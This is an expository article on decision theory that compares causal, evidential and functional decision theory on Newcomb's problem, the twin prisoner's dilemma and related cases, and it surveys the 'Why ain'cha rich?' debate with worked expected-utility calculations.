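# Evaluating decision theories on Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

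## Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and three decision theories

Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma are thought experiments in decision theory, the branch of philosophy concerned with what a rational agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor stocks two boxes according to a forecast of whether the agent will take one or both, and she then chooses. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against someone who reasons just as she does. In both cases, her choice is strong evidence about something she cares about but cannot cause. Problems with this feature are called Newcomb-like.

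Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma matter because they separate two theories that agree in ordinary cases. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on doing it. People who follow CDT predictably get less money in both problems than people who follow EDT, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts against CDT.

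The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick published it in 1969 and returned to it in 1974 and 1993, according to Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). He remarked that almost everyone found the right choice obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over which choice that was. Opinion was still divided in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, in which 39.0% favoured taking both boxes, 31.2% favoured taking one, and the rest gave some other response.

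### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem has a set of options, which are the acts the agent can choose among, and a set of states, which are ways the world might be that affect how each option turns out. The states are defined so that exactly one obtains. Each combination of an option and a state determines an outcome, and the agent's utility for that outcome is a number measuring how much she wants it. Since she rarely knows which state obtains, she also has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability.

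The remaining ingredient is a view of how the states depend on the options, and it causes all the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he had better not study.

The student is relying on dominance. One option dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state, and the principle of dominance forbids choosing a dominated option. The principle fails here because studying makes him more likely to pass. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar case with numbers. Passing has a utility of 5 without study and 1 with it, and failing has a utility of −2 without study and −8 with it. Not studying therefore has the higher utility in both states. But this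 student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. She should study, because the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

Dominance reasoning is therefore safe only when the states are independent of the options, and "independent" can mean several things. A state is logically independent of an act if every combination of the two is possible. It is probabilistically independent if supposing the act does not change the agent's credence in the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Logical independence is too weak a requirement, since a student can study and fail, or loaf and pass. Requiring either probabilistic or causal independence gives the same result in the student's case, because studying helps to cause a pass and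 is therefore evidence of one.

One event can be evidence for another without causing it, though. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it doesn't cause the next toss to land that way. Requiring the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts leads to EDT, while requiring them to be causally independent leads to CDT.

### Newcomb's problem

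Nozick gave no percentage for the predictor's accuracy, but later writers usually do. This section uses the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) by Yudkowsky and Soares, who were then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and its past forecasts of such choices were right 99% of the time. It put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box, and it has since left. The agent knows all of this.

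| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The table relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the agent cares only about money and values it in proportion to the amount, so dollar figures can stand in for utilities. The second is that the predictor is equally good at identifying one-boxers and two-boxers, so the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is 0.99 supposing she one-boxes and 0.01 supposing she two-boxes.

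### What EDT recommends

EDT weights each outcome by the probability of the state conditional on the act. Write P(S | A) for the agent's credence in state S given that she does act A, and u(A & S) for the utility of the outcome that A and S together produce. The evidential expected utility of A, which philosophers often write as V, is then the sum over all the states:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

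For Newcomb's problem the sums are short.

V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $979,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 as the value of one-boxing when they work through EDT; their later calculation for the same act has $990,000.) We can read V as a measure of how much an agent would welcome the news that they will do the act. An agent who learns that they are about to one-box learns that the box very probably contains a million dollars.

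The 99% accuracy makes the gap vivid, but the two theories would still conflict if the predictor were much less accurate. If the forecast is right with probability r, one-boxing has a V of $1,000,000 × r and two-boxing has a V of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r, so one-boxing has the higher V whenever r is above 0.5005. The philosopher David Lewis derived this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), and pointed out that a predictive process little better than chance is enough to make the two theories disagree.

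P(S | A) equals P(S & A) divided by P(A), so it is undefined when the agent is certain that she will not do A. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a follower of EDT who starts out certain that she will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing, and so two-boxes. If she is less than certain, she one-boxes. Followers of some refined versions of EDT, such as the one built on Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", also two-box. "EDT" without a qualifier means the plain theory that maximises V.

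### What CDT recommends

CDT instead evaluates each act by what would happen if one performed it. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, wrote that it is rational to consider this when weighing a major decision. Robert Stalnaker had already suggested, in a 1972 letter to Lewis, that the probabilities of such "if I were to" conditionals should replace conditional probabilities in the formula for expected utility. If I were to take just the opaque box, the forecast would not have been different, because the predictor made it earlier and nothing I do now can affect it.

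Lewis's own formula gets the same result by building causation into the states. He called the states dependency hypotheses. Each one is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Write K for such a hypothesis. The causal expected utility of an act, which philosophers often write as U, is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

The weight differs from the one in the formula for V. It is P(K), the agent's unconditional credence in the hypothesis, which stays the same whichever act she is evaluating.

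Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Either the opaque box holds a million whatever the agent does, or it holds nothing whatever she does. Let p be her credence that it holds the million.

U(one-box) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000 × p

U(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the value of p. Comparing a few values makes it easier to see where the theories disagree.

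| | EDT | CDT, if she is 99% sure the box is full | CDT, if she is 99% sure the box is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Two-boxing | $11,000 | $991,000 | $11,000 |

The last of the CDT columns almost certainly describes a real follower of CDT. She can work out that she will two-box, and she knows that the predictor could work it out too, so she should be nearly sure that the opaque box is empty. She therefore expects about $11,000, which is also EDT's expected value for two-boxing. The two theories differ on the value of one-boxing, which is $990,000 under EDT but $10,000 under CDT, because the opaque box is very probably empty and would still be empty if she took it alone.

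### The dominance argument

The case for two-boxing can be made without the formula. The opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each state, so it dominates. Because her act has no causal influence on the states, defenders of CDT see nothing wrong with relying on dominance here.

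Some philosophers think the argument for taking both boxes fails if the predictor is certain to be right, since the agent then seems to be choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. Howard Sobel, whose discussion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, disagreed. He argued that someone who one-boxes before an infallible predictor is sure to get $1 million, but would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

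*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the appeal of the argument with a story. A friend who helped prepare the boxes knows what is in them and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. If the opaque box is empty, the friend will signal "both", because $1,000 is better than nothing. If it is full, the friend will again signal "both", because $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The agent therefore knows the signal in advance, and she can follow the advice without looking, or even without having such a friend.

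Defenders of EDT reply that the dominance argument has the same flaw as the student's reasoning, since the contents of the box are not probabilistically independent of the choice. They can redraw the table with two states that are probabilistically independent of the choice, one in which the predictor was right and one in which it was wrong. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor was right and $0 if not. Two-boxing pays $1,000 if the predictor was right and $1,001,000 if not. Neither option dominates, and with a credence of 0.99 that the predictor was right, the average payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

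But defenders of CDT can make the same objection to the redrawn table. Once the money is in place, whether the forecast is right depends causally on what the agent does, so on their view the redrawn table's states are not independent of her choice. Appealing to dominance alone will not persuade someone who doubts that causal independence is the kind that counts. The argument about the friend is harder to dismiss, because a one-boxer has to accept that it can be rational to act against advice she knows a fully informed well-wisher would give her.

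### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two partners in separate cells, and each must either confess or stay silent. On the textbook's figures, both serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing dominates staying silent because it shortens a prisoner's own sentence by three years if the partner confesses and by one year if the partner stays silent.

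Suppose the partner is similar enough to the agent that she is 80% confident they will choose alike. Her expected sentence conditional on confessing is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. Conditional on staying silent, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years. If the agent cares only about her own sentence, EDT recommends silence. CDT still recommends confessing, because her silence would not cause her partner to stay silent. EDT and CDT can therefore conflict when two ordinary people are only moderately alike, even without a highly accurate predictor.

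The twin version takes the likeness much further. A twin prisoner's dilemma is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against someone whom the story stipulates to reason as the agent does, with no causal link between the choices. Yudkowsky and Soares put it in terms of winnings. The agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other will weigh the same considerations in the same way. If both cooperate they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect they get $1,000 each. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. These are the agent's own winnings:

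| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction, and Lewis argued that the two are the same problem. If the agent is certain that she and her twin will choose alike, the evidential expected utility of cooperating is $1,000,000 and that of defecting is $1,000. If the probability that they choose alike is 99%, the same calculation as before gives $990,000 and $11,000, so EDT recommends cooperating in both cases.

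Let q be the agent's credence that her twin cooperates. Under CDT, cooperating has a causal expected utility of $1,000,000 × q, and defecting has a causal expected utility of $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so defecting is $1,000 better at every value of q. The agent's cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin was cooperating, but it would not cause her twin to cooperate, and a follower of CDT chooses acts only for their effects. She and her twin reason the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each, whereas two followers of EDT would have gotten $1,000,000 each.

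### A third theory, and a dispute about money

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both CDT and EDT. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. An agent that follows FDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

On these two problems, followers of EDT and FDT make the same choices and collect the same money, while followers of CDT collect far less. At 99% accuracy, the average one-boxer takes home $990,000 and the average two-boxer $11,000. These averages follow from the description of the case, so the agent can work them out before she chooses. The leading defenders of CDT accept this. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis wrote of one-boxers and of two-boxers like himself, "They have their millions and we have our thousands." He thought that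 this proved nothing against two-boxing, while one-boxers take it as a sign that two-boxers have gone wrong. They disagree about whether a theory of rational choice is better if its followers can be expected to end up with more money.

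## The argument that one-boxers end up richer

One-boxers argue against CDT by pointing out that two-boxers end up poorer. Philosophers call this the argument from riches, or the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the taunt Lewis reported hearing from one-boxers, who asked why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. The taunt leaves out the steps needed to conclude that two-boxers chose badly because they ended up poorer, and most of the dispute is about one of those steps.

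### The premises

The philosopher Adam Bales sets the argument out as follows, for a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

1. Agents who one-box end up with $990,000 on average.
2. Agents who two-box end up with $11,000 on average.
3. So one-boxers end up far richer, on average, than two-boxers.
4. The agent facing Newcomb's problem knows this before she decides.
5. So it is irrational for her to two-box.

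(Bales gives $10,990 in the second premise because he leaves out the $1,000 that a two-boxer also collects when the opaque box is full.) CDT recommends two-boxing, so if the conclusion is true, CDT gives bad advice.

The first two premises are just the averages that follow from the description of the case. Wells remarks in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that nobody needs to test them empirically. The third premise only compares the two averages.

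The fourth premise rules out luck. A lottery winner is richer than people who kept their money, but that doesn't make it rational to have bought the ticket, because she had no reason to expect to win. One-boxers do have reason to expect their money. A two-boxer might still say that she was unlucky, since a few two-boxers do leave with $1,001,000. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) is a dialogue in which a two-boxer, Chloe, says this to a one-boxer, Erica, after both have played with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Erica answers that Chloe's bad luck was predictable. If they each made the same choice over and over, it would become more and more certain that their average winnings would be near the expected figures, which are $900,000 for Erica and $101,000 for Chloe.

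The move from the fourth premise to the conclusion needs a further principle, roughly that an act is irrational if people who do it foreseeably end up poorer than people who do the alternative. The principle has some appeal. In Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University*, a visitor learns that children, animals and freshmen never get shocks from the university's outlets. Only the experts on avoiding shocks put their fingers in and get shocked. It is hard not to suspect that something is wrong with the experts' theory.

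Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend a version of the argument that is about acts instead of people. In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011), they hold that in Newcomb-like problems we can know in advance that the acts EDT recommends have the better return. Their argument, as Weatherson reproduces it in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), starts from the premise that everyone can see that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing. They infer that one-boxing foreseeably does better, so CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. They conclude that if everyone knows this, it is rational to one-box.

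The argument depends on what "foreseeably does better" means. It could mean that one-boxers will foreseeably end up with more money than two-boxers, which follows from the averages. It could also mean that an agent who one-boxes will foreseeably get more than she would have got by two-boxing. Defenders of CDT think the second claim is the one that matters to a person making a choice, and that it is false.

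Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) ties foreseeability to the evidence the agent has when she chooses. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post on the book, replies that this amounts to judging a decision rule by its expected payoff at the time of choice, calculated with probabilities conditional on the act. EDT uses the same calculation, so the argument for EDT would assume EDT. Wells makes the same objection to versions which assume that a rational choice maximises "expected return", because expected return in this sense is just evidential expected utility.

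Wells thinks one-boxers would do better to present their argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT are richer, on average, than followers of CDT, and one-boxers would explain this by proposing that EDT gives rational advice in Newcomb's problem and CDT does not. This version doesn't define rationality in EDT's terms, but it fails if something else explains the difference in wealth better.

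### The reply from unequal opportunity

Defenders of CDT reply that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor offered them more, and that two-boxers make the most of what they are offered. Gibbard and Harper gave this reply first. Lewis endorsed it, as did James Joyce in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). A typical one-boxer faces a full opaque box, so she can have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and she takes the smaller amount. A typical two-boxer faces an empty one, so she can have nothing or $1,000, and she takes the $1,000.

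Lewis argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. The riches were "reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for being predictably irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since the money goes into the box before they act and their irrationality doesn't cause it to be there.

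The general principle behind the argument from riches fails in some cases. Schwarz points out that anyone can choose which plane ticket to buy, and that everyone who flies first class is rich while most people who fly economy are comparatively poor. But nobody should buy a first-class ticket in order to become rich.

### Bluecomb

Wells constructs a closer parallel, which he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a highly reliable observer looks at the agent the day before and, without trying to predict her choice, puts the million in the opaque box if and only if he judges that she has blue eyes.

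Two agents face Bluecomb once a month for many months. Wells stipulates that they forget each round afterwards and always think they are making a one-off choice. Blue has blue eyes and one-boxes every time. Green has green eyes and two-boxes every time. Except in the rare months when the observer makes a mistake, Blue gets $1,000,000 and Green gets $1,000. Blue becomes far richer, but every month she leaves behind $1,000 she could have taken. Green could not have done any better. Wells concludes that Blue is rich and irrational, and Green is poor and rational.

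Suppose an "insane" theory recommends one-boxing in Bluecomb and a "sane" theory recommends two-boxing. If most followers of the insane theory have blue eyes and most followers of the sane theory don't, the insane theory's followers will be much richer on average. They will be richer because the observer favours people with blue eyes, not because the theory gives good advice.

According to Wells, one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem for the same sort of reason as Blue. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain for a neural property, E, that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers don't, and predicts one-boxing if and only if it finds E. The predictor then gives people with E a chance at the million, and one-boxers tend to have E.

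Wealth can still be evidence of good choices. In another of Wells's examples, someone tosses a fair coin and puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. An agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Dudley always pays, so he gains $3,000 half the time and loses $7,000 the other half, an average loss of $2,000 a round. Watson always takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a round on average. Because the coin gives both men the same chances, we can be confident that Watson is richer because he makes better choices. On Wells's view, we can draw conclusions about rationality from average wealth only if the people compared had equal opportunities. He then uses that condition to argue against EDT, and Ahmed disputes his argument in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020).

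Bluecomb shows that people can foreseeably end up richer without choosing better. It is less clear that it settles Newcomb's problem, because the two cases differ in a way that matters to EDT. As Wells points out, the agent in Bluecomb already knows her eye colour, so deciding to one-box gives her no further evidence about what the observer saw, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. The agent in Newcomb's problem has no such independent knowledge of whether she has E, and her choice is strong evidence about it. A defender of EDT can therefore accept everything Wells says about Blue and Green while denying that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue.

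### Whether the opportunities come with the choice

Blue's opportunities depend on her eyes, and she would have had the same opportunities whichever boxes she took. Defenders of EDT say that opportunities in Newcomb's problem are correlated with the choice. One-boxers nearly always have the million in front of them, and two-boxers rarely do. If we compare only people with the same amount in the opaque box, we remove the correlation that makes one-boxing attractive. Two-boxers will come out $1,000 ahead in each group, but defenders of EDT ask why we should group people that way.

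Ahmed makes this argument in his book. According to Schwarz, he grants that two-boxing is best given the agent's situation, but considers this irrelevant. He thinks that people who care about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently are relying on an intuition, and that people who act on that intuition consistently do worse than people who ignore it. He also grants that two-boxers do better over repetitions in which the contents of the opaque box stay the same, but he sees no reason to focus on those repetitions that doesn't already assume CDT.

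So the two sides disagree about when people face the same choice. Gallow illustrates this with a variant in which both boxes are transparent. Fred sees a million in the left box and takes only that box, which Erica and Chloe agree is a mistake. Fred still ends up richer than Erica, whose left box was empty when she played. Erica says the comparison is unfair because she and Fred had different evidence. She thinks people face the same choice when they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She and Chloe shared all of these in the original game, so she thinks comparing their winnings is fair.

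Schwarz thinks two people face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are also the same. So a person choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 faces a different choice from a person choosing between nothing and $1,000, even if neither can tell which choice she faces. He admits that he can't justify this to someone who doesn't already share his view of rationality, but adds that Ahmed can't justify sorting choices by the agent's evidence either.

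Erica has another objection to holding the opportunities fixed, which she makes about a different game but also applies here. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so a habitual two-boxer finds the million in 10% of her rounds. To ask how a one-boxer would have done with the same opportunities, we have to imagine someone who one-boxes every time and finds the million in only 10% of her rounds, which means the predictor is wrong about her 90% of the time. Erica complains that this compares a predictable person with an unpredictable one, when both know that the predictor is reliable. A defender of CDT can answer that whenever we ask what would have happened on a different choice, we hold the earlier forecast fixed, so we will usually be imagining a round in which the forecast is wrong.

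Ahmed argued in 2019 that some philosophers cannot consistently use the reply from opportunity because of what they believe about Frankfurt cases, which are thought experiments about free will named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In one kind, a surgeon wants Jones to vote a certain way and will interfere with his brain if she predicts that he would otherwise vote differently. She predicts that he will vote as she wants, so she does nothing, and he votes that way on his own. Many people think Jones had no opportunity to vote differently, although he is responsible for his vote. But the surgeon has already made her prediction by the time he votes, just as the predictor has already filled the boxes. Ahmed concludes that anyone who relies on the reply from opportunity must accept that certain opportunities are available in Frankfurt cases.

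### Standoff and deadlock

Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept at least part of his reply, that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He tried to show that they did by changing the predictor's rule so that it leaves the million only when it predicts the choice that EDT counts as irrational, whichever that is. The agent is nearly certain that the prediction is correct. If this case were possible, one-boxers would be in the same position as two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

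The case is impossible, because whatever credences the agent has lead to a contradiction. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, EDT favours one-boxing when the agent's credence that the million is there is more than 0.001 higher given that she one-boxes than given that she two-boxes. If the difference is more than 0.001, two-boxing is irrational according to EDT, so the predictor leaves the million for two-boxers, and the agent should think the million much more likely if she two-boxes. If the difference is less than 0.001, one-boxing is irrational, so the million goes to one-boxers and the difference should be close to 1. If it is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million and the difference should be zero.

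A convincing promise to reward a choice makes that choice good news, so EDT recommends it. A follower of EDT can therefore never be sure, when she chooses, that the act she considers irrational will bring the great reward, whereas a follower of CDT can be sure of this in Newcomb's problem. This means one-boxers can consistently reject Lewis's moral and two-boxers can consistently accept it, which Lewis regretfully called a standoff.

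Bales reaches a similar conclusion by asking when it is fair to compare people's winnings. He imagines people with black or blonde hair who each choose between two buttons, labelled "black" and "blonde". Pressing the button that matches their hair pays black-haired people $1,000,000 and blonde people $100, and pressing the other button pays nothing. If 99% of black-haired people and 99% of blonde people press the matching button, those who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99. The blonde people who pressed "blonde" still chose correctly, because pressing "black" would have paid them nothing.

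Bales suggests that this comparison is unfair because the two groups differ in something their decisions don't affect. He therefore proposes that a comparison of winnings reflects how rational people's decisions were only if their circumstances were alike in every respect except the decision itself and whatever it affects. The hair-colour case fails this condition, as it should, because pressing a button doesn't affect anyone's hair.

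Whether Newcomb's problem meets the condition depends on what "makes a difference" means. Defenders of CDT understand it causally. The agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, yet one-boxers and two-boxers usually have different amounts in it, so the comparison is unfair. Many opponents of CDT say that an act makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about. On that reading, the choice makes a difference to the contents of the box, so the comparison is fair. Bales calls the disagreement a deadlock, since the argument from riches succeeds only on the evidential reading, and to insist on that reading is already to reject CDT.

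He thinks a quick argument for CDT assumes its conclusion too. The argument is that people often tell a friend not to bother with something because it won't make a difference, which suggests that rational choice has to do with making a difference. CDT follows if making a difference means causing something, but the two sides disagree about whether it does.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden thought they could break the deadlock with a different problem, which Bales calls Houdini's challenge. Houdini predicts perfectly, and fills three crates, A, B and C, according to which one he predicts the agent will take. People who take A get $1,000,000. People who take C get nothing, because all three crates are empty when Houdini predicts C. Hare and Hedden argue that CDT nevertheless leads a self-aware agent to take C. Crate B pays more than A if Houdini predicted A and the same otherwise, so she is certain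 that she won't take A, and therefore that Houdini didn't predict it. He must then have predicted B or C. C pays more than B if he predicted B and the same if he predicted C, so she takes C.

In Newcomb's problem, each side can cite a comparison on which its own choice does better. In Houdini's challenge, A does better on the evidential comparison, but C does no better on the causal one, because an agent who took C had three empty crates in front of her and would have got nothing from any of them. Hare and Hedden conclude that there is no stalemate in this case. Bales replies that the stalemate never depended on each side's choice doing better on its own comparison. The argument against CDT needs the premise that people who take C do worse, and on the causal comparison they do no worse than they would have by taking A. Only someone who has already rejected that comparison will accept the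 premise. His reply blocks the argument, but it leaves followers of CDT in a weaker position than in Newcomb's problem, where they can say that their choice got them an extra $1,000.

### Wealth and wealth creation

If the point of the game is to make money, a two-boxer who refuses to compare total winnings still has to explain how money relates to rationality. Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, thinks it too drastic to deny any connection, and tries to find one that a follower of CDT can accept.

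She starts with the idea that a rational agent makes the most of the rounds she can expect to face. Gallow's measure uses two acts, because the act being evaluated may differ from the act that determines which rounds to expect. Let R(A | B) be the average winnings from doing A in the rounds that someone who does B should expect to face. As before, K stands for a dependency hypothesis, which in Newcomb's problem specifies whether the opaque box is full or empty.

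R(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × u(A & K)

With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, there are four values to compare.

| | Average winnings from one-boxing | Average winnings from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| In the rounds a one-boxer should expect (box full 90% of the time) | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| In the rounds a two-boxer should expect (box full 10% of the time) | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 she makes in her rounds with the $101,000 Chloe makes in hers. Chloe thinks they should compare the two figures within each row, where two-boxing always makes $1,000 more. She first proposes that an act is irrational if the alternative would have made more in the same rounds.

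Erica finds a problem with Chloe's proposal. In another game, they had to open a black or a white door, and the predictor had put $100 behind the one it thought they would not open. It was right 80% of the time. Whichever door someone opens, they average $20, but they would have averaged $80 in those rounds by opening the other. Chloe's proposal therefore makes both choices irrational, and she doesn't want to say that there is no rational choice.

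Chloe tries a few repairs, including one that judges strategies for picking at random and ignores correlation between the pick and the prediction. Erica objects that this only measures how Chloe would do if she were unpredictable, which she knows she isn't. Chloe then gives up looking for a single set of rounds in which to compare everyone. She agrees to judge each person in the rounds that person should expect, but by how much money their choice wasted rather than how much they ended up with. The waste is the average that the alternative would have brought in those rounds, minus the average that the chosen act brings.

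L(A) = R(not-A | A) − R(A | A)

For one-boxing, this is $901,000 − $900,000, a waste of $1,000. For two-boxing, it is $100,000 − $101,000, or −$1,000, so two-boxing gains $1,000. The predictor's accuracy doesn't change either result. At 99%, one-boxing gives $991,000 − $990,000 and two-boxing gives $10,000 − $11,000, which are again $1,000 and −$1,000.

Chloe's final proposal, for choices between two options, is that an act is irrational if the alternative has a lower L. Two-boxing is then the only rational choice in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing wastes money needlessly. In the game with the doors, the agent wastes $60 whichever door she opens, so Chloe forgives her for the waste and says that she may open either one.

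Erica asks why anyone should care about money earned in this special sense. Chloe answers that when we judge an investor who inherited a fortune, we ask what his choices added to it, not just how rich he is. Erica suggests measuring that by how much a person's fortune changes when she makes her choice, which would credit a one-boxer with the million. Chloe then describes a version in which the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into the agent's bank account the day before. The agent can't check the account and only decides whether to take the other $1,000. If she leaves the $1,000, her fortune doesn't change. Both think this is the same game, so how much someone earns shouldn't depend on when the million arrives.

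The measure also has drawbacks, which Chloe accepts. In a third game, envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take X average $10 and would have had $20 by taking Y, so they waste $10. People who take Y get $20 and would have averaged $90 by taking X, so they waste $70. Chloe says that the agent must take X, even though people who take Y end up with twice as much money. A follower of this theory has to accept that irrational people can end up rich and rational ones poor, and that the reason to make a choice is the wealth it creates.

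Erica says that she gave up the thousand in order to get the million. Chloe replies that the predictor could have made its forecasts for every round before the first one began, in which case the millions were there before Erica gave up anything. Erica grants that she didn't cause them to be there, but leaving the thousands behind is evidence that they are, and she thinks that is enough for her to take credit for them. They now disagree about what it takes for a choice to earn money, which is the same disagreement that Bales found over making a difference. When Chloe asks, Erica says she hasn't been persuaded of anything.

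## Problems in which each theory's followers lose money

Followers of EDT end up richer than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem. If average winnings show which theory is better, it matters whether followers of EDT also do well in other problems. Defenders of CDT have looked for problems in which followers of EDT do badly, and critics of CDT have looked for problems more damaging to CDT than Newcomb's.

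### The smoking lesion

A well-known case against EDT is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes the people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking doesn't cause it. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

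If she thinks that smokers have the lesion and other people don't, the calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining has a V of $990,000 and smoking has a V of $11,000, so EDT recommends refraining. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking is worth $1,000 to her and can't give her the lesion.

In this problem, followers of EDT do worse on average than followers of CDT. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that it is equally common among followers of each theory. Half of each group gets cancer, so the followers of CDT average $501,000 and the followers of EDT average $500,000. In Newcomb's problem, a group of one-boxers finds more full boxes than a group of two-boxers because the predictor responds to how people choose. The lesion doesn't, so those who refrain just give up $1,000.

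Defenders of EDT usually reply with Ellery Eells's tickle defence. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and the agent can presumably notice that desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Suppose that 80% of people with the desire have the lesion. Once she notices the desire, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 whether or not she smokes, because smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794 on either choice. Refraining has a V of $206,000 and smoking has a V of $207,000, so EDT recommends smoking.

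This defence also leads EDT to recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the predictor works from beliefs and desires that the agent can notice in herself. EDT's followers then lose the millions that the argument from riches relies on. Someone who wants EDT to recommend both smoking and one-boxing has to hold that the lesion works through a desire the agent can notice, while the predictor relies on something she can't notice.

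Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion against EDT early in their paper, but they later call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If the agent lives among followers of EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking isn't a sign of the lesion in her population. She can be right that it is a sign only if she lives among people who decide differently from her, and knows neither this nor her own desires. She therefore loses the $1,000 at least partly because she has false beliefs about people like herself, and false beliefs can make the followers of any theory do badly.

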